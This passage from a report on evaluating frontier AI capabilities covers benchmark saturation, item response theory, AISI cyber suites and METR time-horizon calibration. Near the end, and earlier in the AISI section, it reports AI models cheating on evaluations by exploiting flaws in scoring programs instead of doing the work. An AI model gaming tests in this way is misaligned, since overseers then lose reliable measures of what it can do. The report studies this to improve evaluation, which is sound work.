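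A high average score is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how precisely the benchmark still measures the top models. Item response theory is a more direct way to check.

### Test information

Test information is a measure of how precisely a set of items measures ability at a given level. For the 2PL model, it is

I(θ) = Σ aⱼ² Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)

where the sum runs over all items, and aⱼ and Pⱼ are the discrimination and the chance of success for item *j*. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√I(θ).

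In the Rasch model every discrimination is 1, so each item contributes P(1 − P) of information, where P is the tested AI model's probability of success. This is largest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. It shrinks towards zero as either becomes certain, because testers learn almost nothing from a result they could already predict.

The table shows what happens with forty Rasch items that all have a difficulty of 0.

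| Ability | Chance of success per item | Expected score out of 40 | Test information | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.32 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 29.2 | 7.9 | 0.36 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 38.1 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 14% |
| 4 | 98% | 39.3 | 0.7 | 1.19 | 48% |

The expected scores of models with abilities of 0 and 1 differ by about nine items, so the test separates them well. Models with abilities of 3 and 4 are just as far apart in ability, but their expected scores differ by only one item. If these two each took the test once, the weaker model would match or beat the stronger one about a third of the time.

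When a model gets a perfect score, its best-fitting ability is infinite, because the chance of solving all forty items keeps rising with ability. The designer can still set a lower limit, since a model with an ability below about 2.6 would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. But the score gives no upper limit, which a developer needs to show that a model is below a danger threshold. A model with an ability of 4 gets a perfect score on nearly half of all runs, so even the standard error of 1.19 understates the uncertainty.

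Adding more items of the same difficulty helps very little. The designer would need about 566 items of difficulty 0 to measure an ability of 4 as precisely as 40 items of difficulty 4 would. Items that are far too hard are equally uninformative, because every model fails them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use the same idea in an economic model, where an item separates the best models most sharply when its difficulty is close to their ability. They expect the cost of replacing such items to rise ever more steeply as models improve, because few experts can write them, but they assume this in their model rather than show it.

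A faulty item can also hide saturation. If the grading script for one of the forty items rejects every answer, even a model of unlimited ability will score 39. That score corresponds to an ability of about 3.7, so the test appears able to measure stronger models even though no model can score higher.

### Counting the hard items that remain

Headroom is the part of a benchmark that the strongest models still often fail. The simplest measure is the gap between the top score and 100%. A more specific measure is the number of items whose difficulty exceeds the strongest model's ability in a Rasch fit.

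*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reports this number for a benchmark of 250 tasks in which an AI agent has to find and repair security flaws that the researchers planted in real open-source software. It tests defence, so it isn't a dangerous-capability evaluation, but designers could run the same check on a suite of attack tasks.

Eleven agents attempted every task four times. According to the Rasch fit, 66 tasks had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so it would be expected to solve each of them less than half the time. Refitting the model 300 times on resampled data gave a 95% interval of 48 to 78 tasks, so even at the lower end, about a fifth of the benchmark is hard for the best agent.

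A benchmark can have headroom and still fail to separate the strongest models. The four leading agents, built on Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, solved between 64% and 67% of tasks per attempt, and the intervals around their estimated abilities overlap. The benchmark does clearly separate them from weaker agents. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates are 77% for the top group, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the bottom group. Since many tasks are still hard for the leaders, the most likely explanation for the tie is that they are about equally good overall. Their strengths differ, though, since Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never solved.

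An unsolved task counts as headroom only if a model could solve it. For 20 of the 250 tasks, no agent succeeded in any of its four attempts. The results put a lower limit on the difficulty of these tasks but no upper limit, which mirrors the problem with perfect scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues accepted a task only if a reference repair passed all its checks, so broken tasks probably don't explain many of the failures.

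Some of the failures may still have little to do with ability. The researchers stopped each attempt after an hour and counted it as a failure if a safety filter blocked the request. A longer time limit or a more permissive filter could therefore reduce the headroom even if the models didn't improve. Retries also reduce it. With four attempts each, the top three agents together solved 226 tasks, leaving only 24 unsolved.

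### A cyber suite that ran out of long tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has described how one of its dangerous-capability evaluations saturated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers its "narrow" cyber suite, in which models must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, using skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists 95 tasks in the suite, in four tiers of difficulty.

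AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the new estimate did not depend on any one model.

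Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. They also came close to solving the whole suite. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

To locate an 80% horizon, a tester needs tasks long enough for the success rate to fall to 80%. The suite has hardly any tasks that long for these two models, so their horizons depend on extrapolation and have very large upper error bars. Like a perfect score on forty items, the results show that the models are at least very capable without putting a useful upper limit on their ability.

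AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Results from more models would normally settle this, but many of them would hit the same ceiling on this suite. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering. The agreement between the two sets of results supports the earlier trend, but METR is short of long tasks too, so it adds little about models that are too capable for either set of tasks to measure.

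The suite may still contain hard tasks of another kind. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. If AISI tested GPT-5.5 under similar conditions both times, the model solved nearly all the longest tasks but failed more than a quarter of the expert-level ones. AISI acknowledges that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI, so a model can solve a suite's longest tasks and still fail hard ones. The expert tier clearly separates the top two models from the other two, but the 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos Preview is too small to rank them confidently.

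Near-perfect scores can also have causes other than skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Designers should therefore read transcripts of the successful attempts before concluding that a suite has become too easy, though cheating may not explain the results for these two models.

### Longer attacks, scored by steps

For a harder test, AISI turned to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many stages. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a small corporate network and has to complete a 32-step attack. Neither this range nor AISI's second one, "Cooling Tower", has active defences.

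The ranges are harder than the narrow suite, but the strongest models can already finish them. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Mythos Preview seems twice as reliable on The Last Ones, but ten attempts are too few to establish this. If the two models had the same chance of success, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. If one model finishes three times out of ten, the other would have to finish nine times for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Digital Watch's summary of an earlier AISI evaluation reports 2 completions out of 10 for GPT-5.5, but a difference of one completion between reports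 is unremarkable with so few attempts.

If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need almost 50 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, so the comparison could require nearly 5 billion tokens per model. AISI has since released optstop, an open-source tool that saves computing power by continuing tests only where the results remain uncertain. Testers can then use more of their computing budget for close comparisons, but the tool doesn't make a small number of attempts more informative.

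Counting the steps completed is a cheaper way to get more information from each attempt. Suppose two models never finish the range, so a pass-or-fail score would be zero for both. One completes an average of 16 steps and the other 20, and both vary by about 4 steps from run to run. With ten attempts each, the difference of 4 steps has a standard error of about 1.8, so it is probably real.

The 32 steps are not equivalent to 32 separate items, however, because a model that gets stuck at one step may never reach the steps that depend on it, even if it could have completed them easily. A very hard step can therefore leave several models with the same count and hide differences between them. Steps may also vary in difficulty, so going from 10 to 12 may require much less skill than from 28 to 30. Treating the steps as independent items in an IRT model would make the error bars too narrow.

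Step counts also saturate once models regularly finish, because two models that complete all 32 steps get the same score however easily they did it. AISI says it is developing new ranges, improving the existing ones and adding active defences. With only two ranges so far, it has not used them to estimate time horizons.

### How token budgets change the gap

Whether a benchmark separates the strongest models also depends on how much testers let them read and write. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons. Without the limit, success rates on the narrow suite are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it understates what the models can do, and the estimated horizons apply only under that limit.

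On the ranges, by contrast, increasing the token budget separates models more. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from a larger budget, and that performance would probably still be rising at 100 million tokens. A small budget would therefore make new and old models look more alike than they are.

Test information explains the difference. Extra tokens raise a model's chance of success, much as higher ability would. On tasks the model already solves most of the time, they push its success rate towards 100%, where each attempt gives less information about its ability. On tasks it seldom solves, they bring the rate closer to 50%, where each attempt gives the most information. A designer therefore can't assume that either a larger or a smaller budget will always improve discrimination.

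McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of token budgets more systematically. Their main experiment covered three generations each of Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They kept the prompts and agent software the same and gave the models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limit. Models could also submit new answers repeatedly. Larger budgets substantially improved results on several benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

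The researchers also analysed earlier AISI data on ten models attempting 71 hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and on five models attempting The Last Ones. These runs were not part of the controlled experiment, so they are weaker evidence about differences between generations. The software notified models when they had completed a task, which is fairly realistic because real attackers usually know when an attack has worked.

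McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance against tokens used and comparing model generations at the same token budgets over a wide range. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the evaluation has measured only part of what the model can do. If it is flat, the tester still needs to check that a timeout or turn limit isn't responsible. Results at higher token budgets are more relevant to attackers with more money.

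In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI reports that raising the token budget also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. The 4.7-month doubling time is therefore specific to models given 2.5 million tokens per task, and a larger budget could give a different rate on the same suite.

### Looking for ability in solved tasks

New benchmarks take time to build, so some researchers have tried to get more information from saturated ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* could predict ability from correct solutions to saturated items because two models may solve the same task in very different ways.

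The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they came out. For each new group, they used models from the previous half-year as references. They treated an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models had solved it, and used the remaining, harder items to measure every model's actual ability. They compared four methods of prediction on 16 new models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026:

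- Text features, such as the length of a solution and how often it contains words that express doubt.
- Embeddings, which turn each transcript into a list of numbers representing its content.
- Absolute scoring, in which an AI judge reads one solution and rates the model's capability from 1 to 10.
- Pairwise judging, in which an AI judge reads two correct solutions to the same task and picks the one from the more capable model.

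The baseline was to assume that every new model had the average ability of the reference models. Pairwise judging was by far the most accurate method, and also the most expensive:

| Method | Mean squared error, all domains | Mean squared error, cyber | Cost per half-year group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 1.39 | none |
| Text features | 0.86 | 1.57 | none |
| Embeddings | 1.01 | 1.29 | a few cents |
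| Absolute scoring | 1.01 | 1.48 | $2–7 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.26 | $55–105 |

Pairwise judging first compares the reference models with one another to measure how the judge's choices relate to known differences in ability. Suppose the judge picks the better of two reference models 73% of the time when their abilities differ by one unit. If it also picks a new model over a reference model with an ability of 0.5 in 73% of comparisons, the new model's estimated ability is 1.5. The method combines many such estimates and presents every pair of solutions in both orders, in case the judge favours the first.

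The cost is small compared with running models on a cyber range. Using a tenth of the items, at about $6 per group, was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cyber. More comparisons didn't always help, because they also repeat the judge's systematic mistakes. In one published example, the judge preferred a physics solution because it included an explicit derivation, but missed an error in it.

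A method can also beat the baseline without separating the strongest models. Most of the baseline's error comes from the gap between generations, so a method can do much better by detecting that new models are stronger than old ones. In cyber, the eight models from early 2026 had estimated abilities between 1.1 and 2.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The typical error of pairwise judging for these models was larger, at about 0.45, so predicting their average ability for all eight would have been more accurate. Pairwise judging might still rank the models correctly if its errors mostly shift them all in the same direction, but beating the baseline doesn't show that it does.

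The results were also weaker when saturation was more complete. In the main test, some of the new models still failed some of the "saturated" items. When the researchers kept only items that every model had solved, the method's error rose from 19% to 40% of the baseline's error in cyber, and from 33% to 118% in science, where it was worse than the baseline.

Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge also raised the mean squared error in cyber from 0.20 to 0.75, and developers of closed models often keep that reasoning private. Without that reasoning, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for six closed models in coding. But the judges underestimated the ability of the first reasoning models. Their mathematics predictions for these models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, which means underestimating the odds of success on a typical item by a factor of 8 to 20.

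The method depends most on having strong, recent reference models. Removing the strongest references reduced accuracy much more than removing the weakest. For predictions of the early-2026 models' science ability, the mean squared error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. Assigning the new models the average ability of the late-2025 references gave an error of 0.45, so pairwise judging with the early-2025 references was no better than this crude guess. Someone also has to measure the references' ability on items that are not yet saturated, so a designer who relies on old transcripts will still need new, harder tasks before long.

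## Does the score stay calibrated for the most capable systems?

Until harder tasks are ready, testers can estimate the ability of the strongest models only by extending a curve fitted mostly to easier tasks. The best-documented example is METR's time horizon for frontier models. METR has published its results and examined its own errors in unusual detail, and outside researchers have refitted the data with other statistical models.

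Time horizons suit this kind of check because the fitted curve gives a predicted success rate for every task length. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, for example, should succeed on half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.

### How METR fits the curve

The current suite, which METR released in January 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it paid professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then models the chance of success as

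P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the AI model's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the 2PL model, with log *h* as ability and log *t* as difficulty. However, the difficulty comes from measured human times instead of the AI results, and the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the item.

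The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For *p* = 80%, this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured by March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. This implies a slope of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

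METR fits the curve separately for each AI model, choosing the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 in a family. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without the weights, a model that happened to be good at one large family would look stronger than it is, although dropping them changes the horizons by less than 10%.

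The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap. The analyst draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve to the resampled data. Repeating this many times shows how much the horizon might have varied with a different set of tasks from the same source.

Resampling only the attempts would make the intervals much too narrow, because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length.

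### Failures on easy tasks

A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person only a few minutes, but language models sometimes fail such tasks. The fitting method penalises confident mistakes heavily. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much against the curve as a failure on a task predicted at 50%. Failures on short tasks therefore make the best-fitting curve flatter, because a flatter curve predicts success on those tasks less confidently.

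Flattening the curve lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks and raises it on long ones. For a very strong model, the 50% point is near the long end, where the suite has few tasks to constrain the curve, so the 50% horizon comes out too high. The 80% point is nearer the short end, so the 80% horizon comes out too low.

METR demonstrated this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes was a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The two pairs of horizons imply roughly these predictions:

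| Human time for the task | Predicted success, real data | Predicted success, altered data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

The two curves nearly agree at 4 hours but are 11 points apart at 24 hours, even though the alteration changed no long tasks. A designer's estimate of how Opus 4.6 handles day-long tasks therefore depends partly on how often the model makes mistakes on trivial ones.

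No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially under the same change, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the limit of what the suite can measure. So a curve can look well calibrated for years and become miscalibrated only when a model is strong enough to approach that limit.

A programming mistake also flattened the curves. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software applied regularisation, a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Analysts often use regularisation to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but here it pulled every slope towards zero, the value at which task length makes no difference. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it would also have made progress look slightly faster than it was.

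### Which curve predicts best?

If the logistic curve handles easy tasks badly, another shape might do better. METR tried about a dozen alternatives on the same data. Some capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would be less surprising. Others replaced the logistic formula with one that approaches 100% more slowly. Others minimised squared error instead of maximising likelihood, which makes near-certain predictions less influential. A few dropped the formula and smoothed the observed success rates. One kept the logistic formula but gave all AI models the same slope.

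For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was again the most sensitive.

METR used leave-one-family-out validation to find out which curves predict best. For each AI model and each family of tasks, it fitted the curve without that model's attempts at that family, predicted the model's success rate on each of the missing tasks, and compared the predictions with the real results. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the model's results on the rest of the family would have revealed much about its success rate on the missing task.

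The common slope had the lowest error by both squared error and likelihood. The differences between individual slopes apparently reflect so much noise that it is better to ignore them. Based on METR's figures, a common slope puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, some 30% below the published figure. Several other curves, including the original logistic one, did about equally well in the test, so the result is not strong evidence against any of them.

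Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed that a common slope predicts better than METR's usual method. They compared the two using 26 AI models, and the common slope did better on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy.

These tests provide less evidence about the top of the scale than about the middle. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, so most of the held-out tasks are shorter, and a curve can score best by predicting those well. A common slope also assumes that the strongest model's success rate falls off at the same pace as other models' as tasks get harder. Because the tests hold out tasks rather than whole AI models, they would not have shown whether this assumption fails for the next generation.

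Nguyen and Fithian then questioned an assumption shared by most of METR's alternatives, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, common to all AI models, that could never slope downwards. In the fuller of their two statistical models, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, related tasks share part of that difference, and repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. They report that their estimates predict held-out results better than the common-slope version does.

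The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

This may also explain some of the failures on easy tasks. If two-minute tasks are harder for AI than a straight line implies, models will fail them more often than METR's curve predicts, and not just through random slips. METR's 99.5% cap supports this reading a little, because on its own it lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 only to about 11 hours 10 minutes, compared with 9 hours when METR removed the failures. But METR chose 99.5% without much deliberation, and a lower cap might have had a larger effect.

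### Which tasks go into the suite?

The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, so AI developers could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. When METR left these tasks out, most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop comes from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 solved three of them in every attempt, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had success rates of 0%, 25% and 50% on them. On a fourth, the success rate rose from 25% to 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR for contamination did not suggest that the model had memorised them. The problems call for step-by-step optimisation, which Opus 4.6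 also does well elsewhere, so the gain may well be real. If so, a handful of tasks that happened to suit one model added almost 5 hours to its horizon.

The move to the current suite is another test of the same kind. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Nearly all the new horizons were within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of their tasks.

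METR changed its agent software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both versions to separate the two effects. Changing the software had less effect than changing the tasks, but the effect was not always negligible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while Opus 4.5 had horizons of 289 and 270 minutes.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. The bootstrap is designed to capture this uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

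### How long do the tasks take people?

The curve treats each task's human time as exact, but the times are rough. By comparing different people's times on the same task, METR estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about 3 of the true value. If nobody has successfully completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 4. A task with an estimated length of 16 hours could easily take 5 hours or 50.

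Task lengths are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. When lengths are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are also likely to include many whose lengths are too high by chance. If a model solves a task listed at 20 hours that really takes 10, its time horizon will look longer than it is.

One simple check was to cap every task length at 8 hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths cannot be the main reason for the long horizons. However, the cap does not correct errors in task lengths below 8 hours.

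METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds noise to the task lengths because the existing noise can't be removed directly. METR multiplied the lengths by random factors to create 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve to each dataset, and measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew. It then extended the trend back to estimate the horizon at zero noise.

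For Opus 4.6, the fitted trend implies that doubling the noise in the data would raise the 50% horizon by about 57% on average. Dividing the published horizon by 1.57 gives a noise-free estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes. Removing the noise raises the estimated 80% horizon slightly, to 1 hour 16 minutes, because noise also flattens the curve.

This extrapolates beyond the data. In simulations with that much extra noise, the horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes did not change and sometimes rose by 150%. METR's best guess is that correcting for noise would lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

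Encouragingly, different curves give closer estimates after the correction. The adjusted horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes with individual slopes and 7 hours 51 minutes with a common slope. Before the correction, the two estimates were more than 3 hours apart.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts. If the people who fail would have needed longer than those who succeed, the average is too low, and so are the horizons. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR lists this as a change it had not yet made, so the combined effect of the two corrections is unknown, and the direction of the overall error in human times is unclear.

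ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human task times through the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because if every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

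This makes the trend more trustworthy than any single horizon, at least as far as human times are concerned. But a safety threshold depends on the level of the horizon. METR found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023. At those rates, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the estimated date on which models cross a threshold by three and a half to five months. ErnestScribbler also points to a bias that could affect the trend itself, though it can't be tested with the available data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest.

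### Where the tasks run out

All these errors grow as a model approaches the longest tasks. No task takes more than 30 hours, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 take 16 hours or longer. Solving one more of those five changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points.

METR had already increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 to deal with this problem. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 5 to 66 hours, which puts the upper end at more than five times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

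In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but gave only a lower limit, "at least 16 hours". Metavert reports an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At the same time, METR put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Test information is low in that range, as it is at the top of any nearly saturated benchmark.

Cheating makes the problem much worse. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review suspicious runs before deciding whether to change the score. These corrections are usually routine. But in a June 2026 post, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model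 cheated.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. Rescoring can have such a large effect because the suite has so few long tasks. If most cheating attempts at those tasks count as successes, there are hardly any failures to bring the curve down to 50%, and the fitted horizon moves far beyond the data.

It isn't obvious whether METR should score cheating as failure or success. Scoring it as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Scoring it as success credits the model with hours of skilled work it never did, although in a test of hacking ability, finding an unintended way past a check may be part of the dangerous skill. A single time horizon doesn't show which rule was used, so a developer comparing it with a threshold needs to see the result under each rule.

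METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks than before.

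Longer tasks should constrain the top of the curve better. They also rely more on estimated human times, which are noisier than measured ones, because it is expensive to pay several professionals to spend weeks on the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of AI difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. If the plot had another flat stretch, for example between 20 and 100 hours, a model's horizon could rise through that whole range with very little improvement in the model.

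### Is it enough to stay inside the intervals?

METR replies to most of these concerns that reasonable changes to the method generally leave the estimates inside its confidence intervals. For Opus 4.6, the changes compare as follows. Figures marked "about" are rounded or calculated from percentages that METR reports.

| Change to the method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
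| Failures under 15 minutes replaced with successes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Common slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| SIMEX correction | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Every 50% horizon in the table is between 5 and 66 hours. METR has been open about how wide that range is. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

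But an estimate can easily stay inside such a wide interval. The bootstrap measures how much the horizon might vary with other tasks, assuming that the curve and the human times are right. An error in the curve shifts the whole interval, and nearly all the changes METR tried shift it downwards and can add up. Leaving out the public tasks and correcting for noise brings the horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, and capping the success rate at 99.5% as well brings it to 5 hours 9 minutes, almost at the bottom of the interval. The true value should rarely be so close to the edge of a 95% interval, so if all three changes are justified, the published interval is too high.

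Overestimating the 50% horizon at least errs on the side of caution, but the published 80% horizon tends to be too low. Every change in the table except the restriction to private tasks raises it, by up to about 80%. A developer who relies on the published figure to judge what a model can do reliably, without a person checking its work, might therefore underestimate the strongest models.

Better statistics alone are unlikely to settle which estimate is right. In an outside Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, four statistical models fitted the existing results equally well, with similar Brier scores, but gave different forecasts. The Brier score averages over all attempts, and few of those were at the longest tasks, where the models would be easiest to tell apart.

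METR's own trends show how quickly such differences grow. On the same suite, the horizon doubles every 131 days if the analyst fits the trend from 2023, and every 89 days if the analyst fits it from 2024. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, the first rate leads to about 83 hours after a year and the second to about 206 hours.

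## Does calibration hold within groups of tasks and models?

A statistical model can predict the average success rate correctly and still be wrong about particular kinds of tasks or AI models, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. For example, a new AI model may do better than predicted on web exploitation and worse by the same amount on reverse engineering. The overall prediction then looks accurate, even though the developer has underestimated the AI model's skill at web exploitation.

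Four kinds of groups matter most for dangerous capabilities:

- Task domain, because a safety threshold usually concerns one domain, such as cyber or biology.
- Developer or model family, because models trained in similar ways may share strengths that a single ability score does not capture.
- Agent software, because a change of software noticeably altered some of METR's time horizons.
- Public and held-out items, because developers may have trained on the public ones.

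### How pooling flatters a result

Pooling can also make discrimination look better. Suppose a predictor gives every question in an easy set an 80% chance of success and every question in a hard set a 20% chance, and both figures match the sets' actual success rates. Within each set, every question gets the same prediction, so the AUC is 0.5. If the sets are the same size, the pooled AUC is 0.8, because most of the successes come from the easy set.

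*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) found this effect in real data. The study tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, on 6,020 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. Four of the datasets are part of, or adapted from, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The other six come from LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research.

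The audit concerns JEV's confidence in its own answers, not the calibration of an evaluation, but pooling has the same effect on both. These are the pooled results and those for six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
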